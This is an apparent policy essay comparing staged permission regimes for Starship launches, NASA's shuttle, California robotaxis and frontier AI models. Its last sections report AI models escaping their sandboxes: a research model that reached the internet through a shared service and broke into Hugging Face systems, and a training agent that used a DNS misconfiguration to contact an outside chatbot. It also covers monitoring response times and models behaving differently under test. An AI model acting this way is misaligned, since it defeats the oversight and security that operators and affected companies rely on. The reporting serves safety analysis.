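The FAA judges the danger to the public, not whether the rocket will work. This makes sense if a rocket fails over empty sea, because the company and its customers bear the loss.

Some failures are exempt from this process. A company can agree with the FAA beforehand that certain damage is an expected part of a test. Before the ninth flight of SpaceX's Starship, for example, the agency accepted that the booster might lose the use of its steering fins, restart its engines badly or hit the water hard, as Ex Terra's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9* reported. Such exceptions let a company try something that may well break, but they also mean nobody has to write down why it broke. Accidents outside the licensed activity are exempt too, so the FAA did not treat the explosion of a Starship on a Texas test stand in June 2025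 as a mishap.

### Starship's mishaps since 2023

Starship is the largest rocket ever flown. It has two stages, a booster and a ship that continues to space. SpaceX develops it by flying prototypes and changing them after each test. The table lists the flights from the first launch to mid-2026 that led to mishap investigations, and the number of days from each accident to the FAA's clearance for the next flight. A dash marks a missing figure.

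| Flight | What went wrong | Corrective actions | Days to clearance | Similar failure later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2023 | Fuel leaks and fire in the booster; launch pad broke up | 63 | 209 | Leaks and fire in the ship on Flights 2 and 7 |
| 2, November 2023 | Blocked oxygen filter in the booster; leak and fire in the ship | 17 | 116 | Filter blocked again on Flight 3 |
| 3, March 2024 | Blocked filter in the booster; clogged control valves in the ship | – | 82 | None on Flights 4 to 6 |
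| 7, January 2025 | Vibration, leaks and fire in the ship | 11 | 43 | Ship exploded at a similar point on Flight 8 |
| 8, March 2025 | Engine part failed in the ship | 8 | 77 | Ship failed on Flight 9, from another cause |
| 9, May 2025 | Part failed in the ship's fuel tank system | – | 80 | None on Flights 10 and 11 |
| 12, May 2026 | Booster lost an engine and failed to return properly | – | 52 | Booster failed on Flight 15 |

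On the first flight, the concrete under the launch pad broke up and threw debris into the air. The rocket then went off course, and after its automatic destruct system fired, it took unexpectedly long to break apart. The delay itself endangered the public, because the system is meant to stop a stray rocket from reaching people.

In a letter accepting SpaceX's report, the FAA (2023) counted 63 corrective actions, from a stronger pad to more tests of the destruct system. When SpaceX applied to fly again, it had to provide evidence that it had carried them out, but the FAA would be satisfied once those directly tied to public safety were complete. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that week that the company had finished 57 and that the other six concerned later flights.

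The second flight led to another 17 actions, seven for the booster and ten for the ship, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Closes Starship OFT-2 Mishap Investigation* (2024). SpaceX thought the booster was most likely lost because a blocked filter starved an engine of oxygen. The company changed the hardware and the FAA accepted the changes, but the filters became blocked again on the third flight. The changes had helped, because this time the booster got as far as trying to land, but SpaceX had to improve the filters again. The FAA had checked that the company had a plausible cause and a fix, but had not required it to demonstrate that the filter would stay clear in flight. In the UK Resilience Academy's terms, SpaceX had identified the lesson and acted on it before anyone had evidence that the fix worked.

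Whether a failure counts as a repeat also depends on how broadly one defines the lesson. After the first flight, SpaceX redesigned hardware "to prevent leaks and fires", in the FAA's words. Leaks then caused fires on Flights 2 and 7, but in a different stage of the rocket and for different reasons. A company that defines each lesson narrowly could count such fires as new failures and truthfully report that it has never repeated a mistake.

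### The losses of January and March 2025

Flights 4, 5 and 6 needed no mishap investigation. SpaceX then introduced a redesigned ship, which caught fire and broke apart about eight and a half minutes into its first flight on 16 January 2025. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands. SpaceX concluded that vibrations much stronger than those in ground tests had strained the propulsion system until it leaked.

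SpaceX listed 11 corrective actions. Revill's *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January 'Mishap' Investigations* reports that the FAA verified the company would implement them before the next flight. The agency then cleared Flight 8 with the investigation still open. On 6 March, 49 days after the first loss, the Flight 8 ship exploded over the Caribbean. Reuters' *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes* notes that both failures came in similar phases of flight. More than three weeks after the second explosion, the FAA announced that it had closed the January investigation.

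SpaceX said the January and March failures had distinctly different causes. In March an engine part had failed, and the company said its fixes from January had worked as intended until then. If so, SpaceX had met a condition based on safety learning, and a ship still exploded over the same busy region. The 11 actions dealt with one fault in a new design that probably had several. People under the flight path were at risk from an explosion of any cause, and investigating a single failure reveals little about that overall risk.

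*We're Too Close to the Debris*, a ProPublica investigation by Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), found that the FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption from Starship launches. After one explosion, the pilot of a jet that was carrying 283 passengers and running low on fuel declared an emergency and flew through a debris zone to reach an airport. The FAA did not suspend or revoke Starship's licence, although the law allows it to do so to protect the public.

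The agency did tighten the exposure limit for Flight 9. It extended the area closed to aircraft from 885 to about 1,600 nautical miles and required SpaceX to launch outside peak travel times. Unlike the list of fixes, these restrictions protected aircraft from faults nobody had found yet. Flight 9's ship survived its climb but later lost control and broke up over the Indian Ocean.

Flights 10 and 11 went well. The next mishap came in May 2026, on a flight with a newer version of the engine. One of the booster's 33 engines went out less than two minutes after launch, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026), and the booster later failed to return as planned. The FAA closed its review on 13 July, which cleared SpaceX to launch again that week (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's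 next test flight*, 2026).

The latest launch was Flight 15, on 13 November 2026. The booster malfunctioned, came down in the water and exploded. The ship reached orbit, and the launch pad's mechanical arms caught it on its return, the first time SpaceX had caught a ship coming back from space (PBS News, *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*, 2026). As with Flights 7 and 8, two failures in the same stage do not prove that the same fault came back.

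### Lessons written by the company

After four of the first six mishaps, the next flight also had a mishap. Yet the rocket clearly improved. It failed minutes after its first launch, and now its ship can return from orbit to the pad. SpaceX had reason to fix a rocket that kept exploding, regardless of what the FAA required, so the record cannot show how much the FAA's condition added.

The falling number of days to clearance is also a poor measure of learning. Environmental reviews and licence changes lengthened the early waits, and the shortest wait came just before Flight 8 failed. The number of corrective actions is a poor measure too, because a list of 63 may mean a thorough investigation or a rocket with many faults.

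A company that investigates its own accident knows the rocket best and wants to stop losing vehicles, but it also wants to fly again soon, which gives it a reason to favour a cause it can fix quickly. GAO found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when a company should lead its own investigation, and had not evaluated whether the practice worked. Most of the people GAO consulted supported the process, though some doubted that companies could investigate themselves credibly. The FAA had paid for independent reviews of some investigations, which partly addresses that doubt.

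Other companies also learn less than they could when accident reports stay private. The FAA withheld the full report on Starship's first flight as proprietary, according to The Texas Tribune's *SpaceX can't launch another rocket until dozens of fixes are made* (2023). SpaceX itself had once learned through failure what others already knew. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* notes that some early failures of its first rocket, Falcon 1, had causes similar to those of failures on rockets first flown decades before. By contrast, the European guideline on first doses of new drugs made the lesson of the TGN1412 trial available to the whole industry.

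### Do organisations learn more from failure?

In *Failing to Learn* (2010), management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined how an organisation's past launches affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Their data covered more than 4,600 attempts to reach orbit from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

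The study used logistic regression, a method that estimates how the odds of an outcome change with several factors at once. The main factors were an organisation's earlier failures and successes, and the model included how quickly the value of each faded. Organisations that had failed more often were less likely to fail again, but they learned little from successes. After a year, they retained 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If the losses continued at those rates, organisations would lose half the knowledge from a failure in about six years and half the knowledge from a success in about eight months.

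The usual regression for detecting learning from failure has a serious weakness, which Bennett and Snyder (2017) demonstrated with random data in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*. They simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, so no learning was possible. When they repeated the simulation many times, the regression indicated "learning from failure" far more often than chance should allow.

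Sorting the attempts by the number of earlier failures shows why. Each group except the last is a run of successes that ends in one failure, because that failure moves the next attempt into a new group. Within a group, the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest. In the regression, successes therefore appear to raise the risk, and past failures appear to lower it, which offsets the effect of the successes.

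Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's paper among those that use this approach, but they did not rerun the launch data. They accept that other controls or changes to the variables can weaken the bias. When they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure. The figures of 89 and 34 per cent are therefore too uncertain for setting a rule, such as how long a company's lessons should count.

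### Challenger and Columbia

NASA, the US space agency, offers a detailed example of forgetting that does not rely on a statistical regression. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in a booster joint. A presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and managers had come to accept the damage as normal.

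NASA spent 32 months redesigning the joint before flying the shuttle again. It also set up a central safety office but did not give it the direct authority over safety that the commission had recommended. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident.

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and its seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 per cent of flights with usable images. Each time the shuttle landed safely, NASA staff took it as further evidence that foam was harmless. An unusually large piece had hit Atlantis in October 2002. Managers put off the deadline for a fix until after the next launch, and then until after Columbia's.

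The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the habits behind the Challenger accident had returned. Over the previous decade the shuttle programme had lost 40 per cent of its budget in real terms, and NASA had cut safety staff while trying to keep to a tight schedule. NASA had a database of lessons learned, but engineers consulted it only occasionally. The board believed that the many reforms after Challenger had even added to the danger, because they encouraged people to think the system was now safe.

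The booster joint did not fail again after NASA redesigned it, because every booster that flew included the fix. But the lesson about taking warning signs seriously depended on people, and it faded as staff, budgets and priorities changed. This fits Madsen and Desai's estimate that 11 per cent of knowledge is lost each year, which would leave about 14 per cent after 17 years, though this is weak evidence.

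A rule triggered by a failed mission would have required nothing of NASA after the Atlantis flight, which counted as a success. Desai recommends studying small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major failures (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

An AI regulator would also need to check that developers still apply the lessons of earlier incidents. A developer can rerun the test for a past fault on every new model, much as NASA built the new joint into every booster. Working practices, such as pausing after an incident as some AI companies have done, are harder to preserve. NASA had to satisfy itself that the shuttle was fit to fly again in 1988, but no outside regulator had to approve its later launches or confirm that the reforms were still in place.

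## Robotaxi permits in California

A company that wants to run robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) in California needs permission from two state agencies, whereas NASA needed no outside permission to fly its shuttle. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private passenger transport, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

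### From safety driver to paid rides

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They require a company to test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table shows the main permits for ordinary cars. The CPUC's conditions come from a framework it adopted in 2020.

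| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Tests with a safety driver at the wheel | Trained drivers, and proof that the company can pay for damage |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment | DMV | Driving outside a test programme | 50,000 more test miles without a driver, a safety case, and data on crashes and other problems |
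| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Free rides with no driver | The DMV's driverless testing permit |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Paid rides with no driver | The DMV's deployment permit, a passenger safety plan and the commission's approval |

A car needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can enter commercial driverless service. Heavy trucks need a million, including 200,000 in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

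The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, requires the company to spread its test miles across the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which it wants the cars to drive. The company must also report the past year's crashes, hard braking and cars that became stuck. Its safety case has to cover equipment faults, dangers that arise even when everything works as designed, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operations. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review the safety case.

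The rules do not require the 50,000 miles to be free of crashes. The mileage requirement ensures that the company has some experience, much as graduated licensing requires a teenager to hold a learner's permit for a number of months. The company must then use its reports and safety case to convince the DMV that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". It may not deploy until the DMV approves, so it bears the cost of any delay. A deployment permit has no end date.

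The CPUC relies on the DMV to judge how well the cars drive, but it has its own requirements and can set its own limits. A company's passenger safety plan must explain, for example, how passengers can get help in a car with no driver. The company must also send the CPUC regular data on its trips.

### Cruise and the missing seconds of video

Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors, moved through these stages quickly. In June 2022 the CPUC let it charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, using up to 30 cars between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo offer paid rides across the city at any hour. The city's fire department had objected, having recorded driverless cars getting in its way more than 50 times that year. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with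 a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and tried to pull over. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

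Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that Cruise showed its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that staff had tried to show the full video to several regulators, but that a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted it. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud, because they expected the regulators to see it in the video.

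On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. It later paid $2 million in federal penalties over its incomplete reports of the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

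Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without a driver before the crash. That record gave little evidence of how a car would behave with a person trapped beneath it, because this happens so rarely. Cruise changed the software within weeks, and under a staged permission, regulators should give credit for that kind of learning. But the DMV no longer trusted what Cruise had said about the crash, so it could hardly rely on the company's description of the fix.

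Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, and companies sign their reports under penalty of perjury. The cars must also store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. This requirement does not cover the seconds after a collision, which is when the Cruise car dragged the woman.

### Waymo's ban from freeways

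Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it also offered freeway rides in five of them. In May 2026 Waymo paused those rides because its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it filed a recall report with the federal road safety regulator, describing more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later that year.

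On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too. Its service on city streets continues, but on freeways it has gone back to the first stage, where it still tests with trained specialists at the wheel.

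The DMV could be this selective because the 2026 rules let it restrict part of a permit. It can reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a human driver in the car. This makes it easier for a regulator to act early, because it does not have to choose between closing a whole service and doing nothing.

Waymo must demonstrate safety learning to regain permission to drive on freeways. Under the rules, a company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem. Potter reports that Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not said how long its review will take.

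The DMV has reason to ask for more than a description of the repair. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May. Waymo had found a problem, reported it and changed its cars, but they drove into a work zone again, much as SpaceX's filters blocked again after their first redesign. The DMV could ask for tests on road closures that Waymo's engineers had not seen when they wrote the new software.

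Waymo's overall record is good. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The company also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury.

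A smaller independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, had a similar result. Over roughly 50 million miles, the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These figures are weaker evidence about freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts objected that the cars had driven only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can also hide a serious weakness in a setting that makes up a small part of those miles.

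Nobody was hurt in the incident on Route 101, so it would not have changed the injury figures. The DMV still treated it as a warning, which NASA's managers failed to do when foam hit the shuttle Atlantis.

### How much a clean record proves

Regulators can compare crash rates once a fleet has had enough crashes to estimate its rate reliably. At an early permit stage, a company may have had no crashes, so the regulator needs to know how high the system's true crash rate could be despite that record.

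If a car has the same small chance *p* of failing in every mile, independently of the other miles, the chance that it drives *N* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*pN*</sup>. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *pN* is about 3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/*N*, the car would therefore have less than a 5 per cent chance of driving *N* miles without a failure. When a car does drive *N* miles without a failure, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*N*.

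A company that completes California's 50,000 miles without a crash can say with 95 per cent confidence that its cars crash, on average, no more than once in about 16,700 miles. The human drivers in the insurance institute's study crashed about once in 246,000 miles. To show with the same confidence that its cars crash no more often than those drivers, the company would need about 740,000 miles without a crash. A car that crashed twice as often as the human drivers would still have about a 67 per cent chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

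Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so measuring a death rate takes far more miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer, 3 divided by that rate, is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12½ years to cover that distance.

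Waymo has driven 271 million miles, which is close to this total, but the total only counts if nobody dies. One person died in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. Waymo did not cause that crash, but if researchers excluded deaths the car did not cause, they would have to do the same for human drivers, which would lower the human death rate and raise the number of miles required. Waymo has also changed its cars and software many times, so no single version has driven anything like this distance.

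The count of serious injuries is more informative because human drivers have many more of them. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as average human drivers, they would have had about 58 serious crashes on average, and a count of three would be almost impossible. Three crashes imply with 95 per cent confidence that the expected number for Waymo's cars was below eight. That is strong evidence about the driving these miles covered, provided that Waymo's estimate for human drivers is sound.

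### The chance that the next stage is clean

The 3/*N* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but not the probability that the next stage will be free of failures. That probability depends partly on what the regulator believed before the first stage began. Bayesian statisticians call this starting belief a prior and update it with the evidence.

One possible starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between zero and one per mile as equally likely. After *n* clean miles, the chance of another *m* clean miles is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). If the second stage is as long as the first, this is almost exactly one half, whether each stage lasts 50,000 miles or 50 million. If the second stage is nine times as long, the chance is only about 10 per cent.

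A uniform prior is pessimistic. It assigns only a one-in-a-million chance that the car fails less than once in a million miles, and an engineer who had tested the car thoroughly would expect better. But anyone who puts the chance of a second clean stage above even needs a reason beyond the first clean stage.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a method for expanding a fleet in stages. The regulator first estimates the probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident, using evidence from before the first stage, such as design checks, simulations and closed-track tests. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty system would fail.

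In simplified form, the chance of a clean next stage is:

(*P* + (1 − *P*) *s*<sup>1+*k*</sup>) / (*P* + (1 − *P*) *s*)

Here *P* is the prior probability that the system is free of faults, *s* is the chance that a faulty system gets through the first stage without failing, and *k* is the length of the next stage divided by the length of the first. Nobody knows *s*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest result.

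Suppose the regulator is 90 per cent confident that a system is free of faults. The table applies the formula to 1,000 imaginary systems that each deserve this confidence.

| | Next stage as long as the first | Next stage nine times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Systems without faults | 900 | 900 |
| Faulty systems that pass the first stage | 49 | 77 |
| Faulty systems that pass both stages | 24 | 7 |
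| Worst-case chance of a clean next stage | 924 out of 949, or 97% | 907 out of 977, or 93% |

The worst case is a system that fails at a moderate rate, because one that failed very often would probably fail the first stage, and one that failed very rarely would probably pass the second stage too. If the two stages are equally long, the most dangerous faulty system has about a 49 per cent chance of passing each.

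Before the first stage, the regulator could be sure only that a stage of any length had at least a 90 per cent chance of being clean. After a clean first stage, that minimum rises to 97 per cent for a next stage of equal length. It never drops below 90 per cent, however long the next stage is, because a system without faults never fails.

A regulator therefore needs most of its confidence at the start. Bishop and colleagues calculate that to reach 95 per cent confidence in a next stage of equal length, it must begin with 82 per cent confidence that the system has no faults. For a next stage ten times as long, it must begin with 93 per cent.

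### How fast a fleet can grow

The method measures stages in total use, so a growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner. A company's record might support 95 per cent confidence in five times as much driving as it has already done. If its fleet stays the same size, one clean year covers the next five. If it adds cars at a steady rate from the start, its total mileage grows with the square of time. The allowance runs out when total mileage reaches six times its present level, counting the miles already driven. That happens when the programme is √6, or about 2.45, years old, so one clean year covers only about the next year and a half.

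A sudden expansion shortens this period further. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, so its confidence extends only ten months ahead. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, its confidence always extends at least 15 months ahead, which gives the regulator more time to collect evidence and decide.

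An AI service can grow much faster than a fleet of cars, because the developer does not have to build a new vehicle for each new customer. If its total use to date doubled every six months, it would use up the same fivefold allowance in about 15 months, however long it had already operated without a failure. A gate that opened on fixed dates could easily come too late, so setting it at a certain amount of use would be safer.

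### Where the starting confidence comes from

This method depends entirely on the first estimate, and well-tested systems have turned out to have serious faults. Bishop and colleagues mention early space shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the control system of the first Ariane 5, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

They also doubt that anyone could be very confident that a car using machine learning on public roads is completely free of faults. A simple vehicle in a mine or factory is a better candidate, because its environment is controlled and a separate safety system can stop it when something is in the way.

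For ordinary roads, they propose starting with confidence that accidents are very rare. In their example, a regulator is 80 per cent confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 per cent chance that the next stage will have no accidents. Each stage can then involve three times as much driving as all the earlier stages combined. The company expands a little more cautiously, from one car in the first month to three in the second and nine in the third. If it then stops growing, its 13 car-months without an accident support another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars. This approximation holds only for early testing, because even a very low accident rate adds up to a substantial risk over a longer period.

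Strong prior evidence can also reduce the distance needed to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. With 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than the human average, the required distance without a death falls from 275 million miles to 69 million, according to earlier research that Bishop and colleagues cite. But a company would need good grounds for such confidence, and has a financial interest in overstating it.

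An AI developer would have to base its starting estimate on evaluations and a safety case. Ninety per cent confidence would be hard to justify for a general model, partly because some models behave differently when they are being tested. A regulator could still use the formula in reverse by deciding how much risk of a serious failure to accept in the next stage, calculating the prior confidence that would require, and asking the developer for evidence to support it.

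The method is also of little use after an accident. A single accident removes the basis for the confidence it provides, which is reasonable if the accident happens after 100,000 kilometres and the target is one per 100 million kilometres. But even a fleet that meets the target will eventually have accidents, and the regulator then needs ordinary crash statistics.

The method also does not account for learning. It assumes that the system stays the same throughout a stage. If engineers find and repair a fault, the system should be safer, but the evidence collected before the repair came from a different version of it.

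### Reusing evidence after a change

An earlier version's record can still serve as a cautious estimate for the new version if the company shows convincingly that the change has not made the system less safe. Bishop and colleagues warn, however, that repairs to machine-learning systems may not reduce the failure rate, which could go up or down with each attempt.

Small doubts about software updates add up quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose a clean first stage gives a 97 per cent chance of a clean second one, but the company updates its software in between. If the regulator is 95 per cent sure that the update made nothing worse, and cautiously assumes a failure if it did, the chance of a clean second stage falls to about 92 per cent. After five such updates, each with an independent 5 per cent doubt, it is about 75 per cent. A company that updates its software every month would need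 either very good tests of each update or a steady supply of new evidence.

The same difficulty arises when the setting changes, even if the system stays the same. A summer of safe driving is poor evidence of safety in winter, and one test car cannot cover all the places where a large fleet will operate.

California's 2026 rules offer a practical compromise. A company with a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven changes:

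- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For each application, the company must update its safety case and complete another 25,000 test miles, half the number required for a first deployment permit. Covington advises companies to allow time for this work when they plan technical changes.

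The mileage requirement is the same whether a company wants to run its cars for an extra hour or take them onto freeways. The company must spread the miles across all the conditions in which it intends to operate, but the rules set no minimum for miles in the new conditions. Even if it drove all 25,000 miles on freeways without a failure, the 3/*N* rule would show only that failures there happen less than once in about 8,300 miles. Most of the evidence that a large change is safe must therefore come from the safety case. The DMV could strengthen the mileage rule by requiring more miles for riskier changes and counting only those driven in the new conditions.

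A company can replace the software that drove its test miles without applying again, as long as the cars stay within their permit and gain no undisclosed functions. This lets Waymo send a fix to thousands of cars quickly, but an update with a new fault can also reach passengers under a permit granted on the basis of the old version's record.

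## How AI companies and the US government stage access to new models

No US agency issues a permit for new AI models comparable to the state permit under which California could order Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways. Developers set most of the conditions for access themselves. In 2026 the federal government also began to influence access through a voluntary review, an agreement with large companies and, in one case, export controls.

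*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares developers' published safety policies. One common element is a commitment to stop developing a model if it gains a dangerous ability before the company has safeguards for it. The company that wants to continue developing the model usually also writes this condition, runs the tests and judges the results.

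OpenAI released a model in stages before any of these policies existed. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It published a small version at once, bigger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It learned something about safety in those nine months, but harmless use of the weaker versions was poor evidence about the strongest one, and OpenAI could not have recalled the weights after publishing them.

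### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI now also requires safety reviews at earlier points. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a review before each move to the next stage. The table is based on a summary of the document by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). "Alignment" means making a model behave as its developer intends, and "classifiers" are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

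| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Evidence for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, simulated attacks, a review of alerts from staff use, and outside testing of the most capable models |
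| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious users | – |

Exposure is limited here mainly by restricting what the model can access, rather than how many people use it. That suits the danger of internal use that Kwon and Casper described. A research project can also be far larger than anything an ordinary customer runs. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion.

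OpenAI considers the move from research to staff use a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect the company's own systems. Before staff get access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. Alerts during staff use later inform the decision on release, as field trials inform decisions on genetically modified crops in Europe.

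The last stage is also divided into steps. OpenAI offers some of its models' strongest abilities in cybersecurity and biology only to experts it has vetted, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it adopted in 2025, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote. A model whose dangerous abilities are rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development.

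### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tightened its rules after one of its models got past the controls that kept it offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This happened in July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability. The model had found a shared service that OpenAI's researchers used to fetch software. Agents that were meant to be separate left each other messages there and reached the internet through it.

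The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a permit that applied only at release would never have covered it.

OpenAI published a report on the breach in August, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. Other AI developers therefore had more to learn from than other rocket companies had after the first Starship flight, because the FAA's report on that flight was not published.

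OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results.) The company used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

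This is close to a staged permission for compute, since a large run depends on evidence from small ones. But OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so an outsider could not tell whether it had met its own condition.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the compute used by the monitored models. If a regulator capped a developer's total compute without exempting monitoring, the developer would have a reason to monitor less.

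### The September pause

In August OpenAI had also described new network controls, designed to stop a single compromised job or service from opening a route to the internet by itself. On 20 September an agent in training found another way to reach the internet while working on a task that involved searching for information. It exploited a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot.

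Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. Under the August procedure, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm when an alert pointed to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work. If this alert pointed to such a breach, they stopped the job two hours late.

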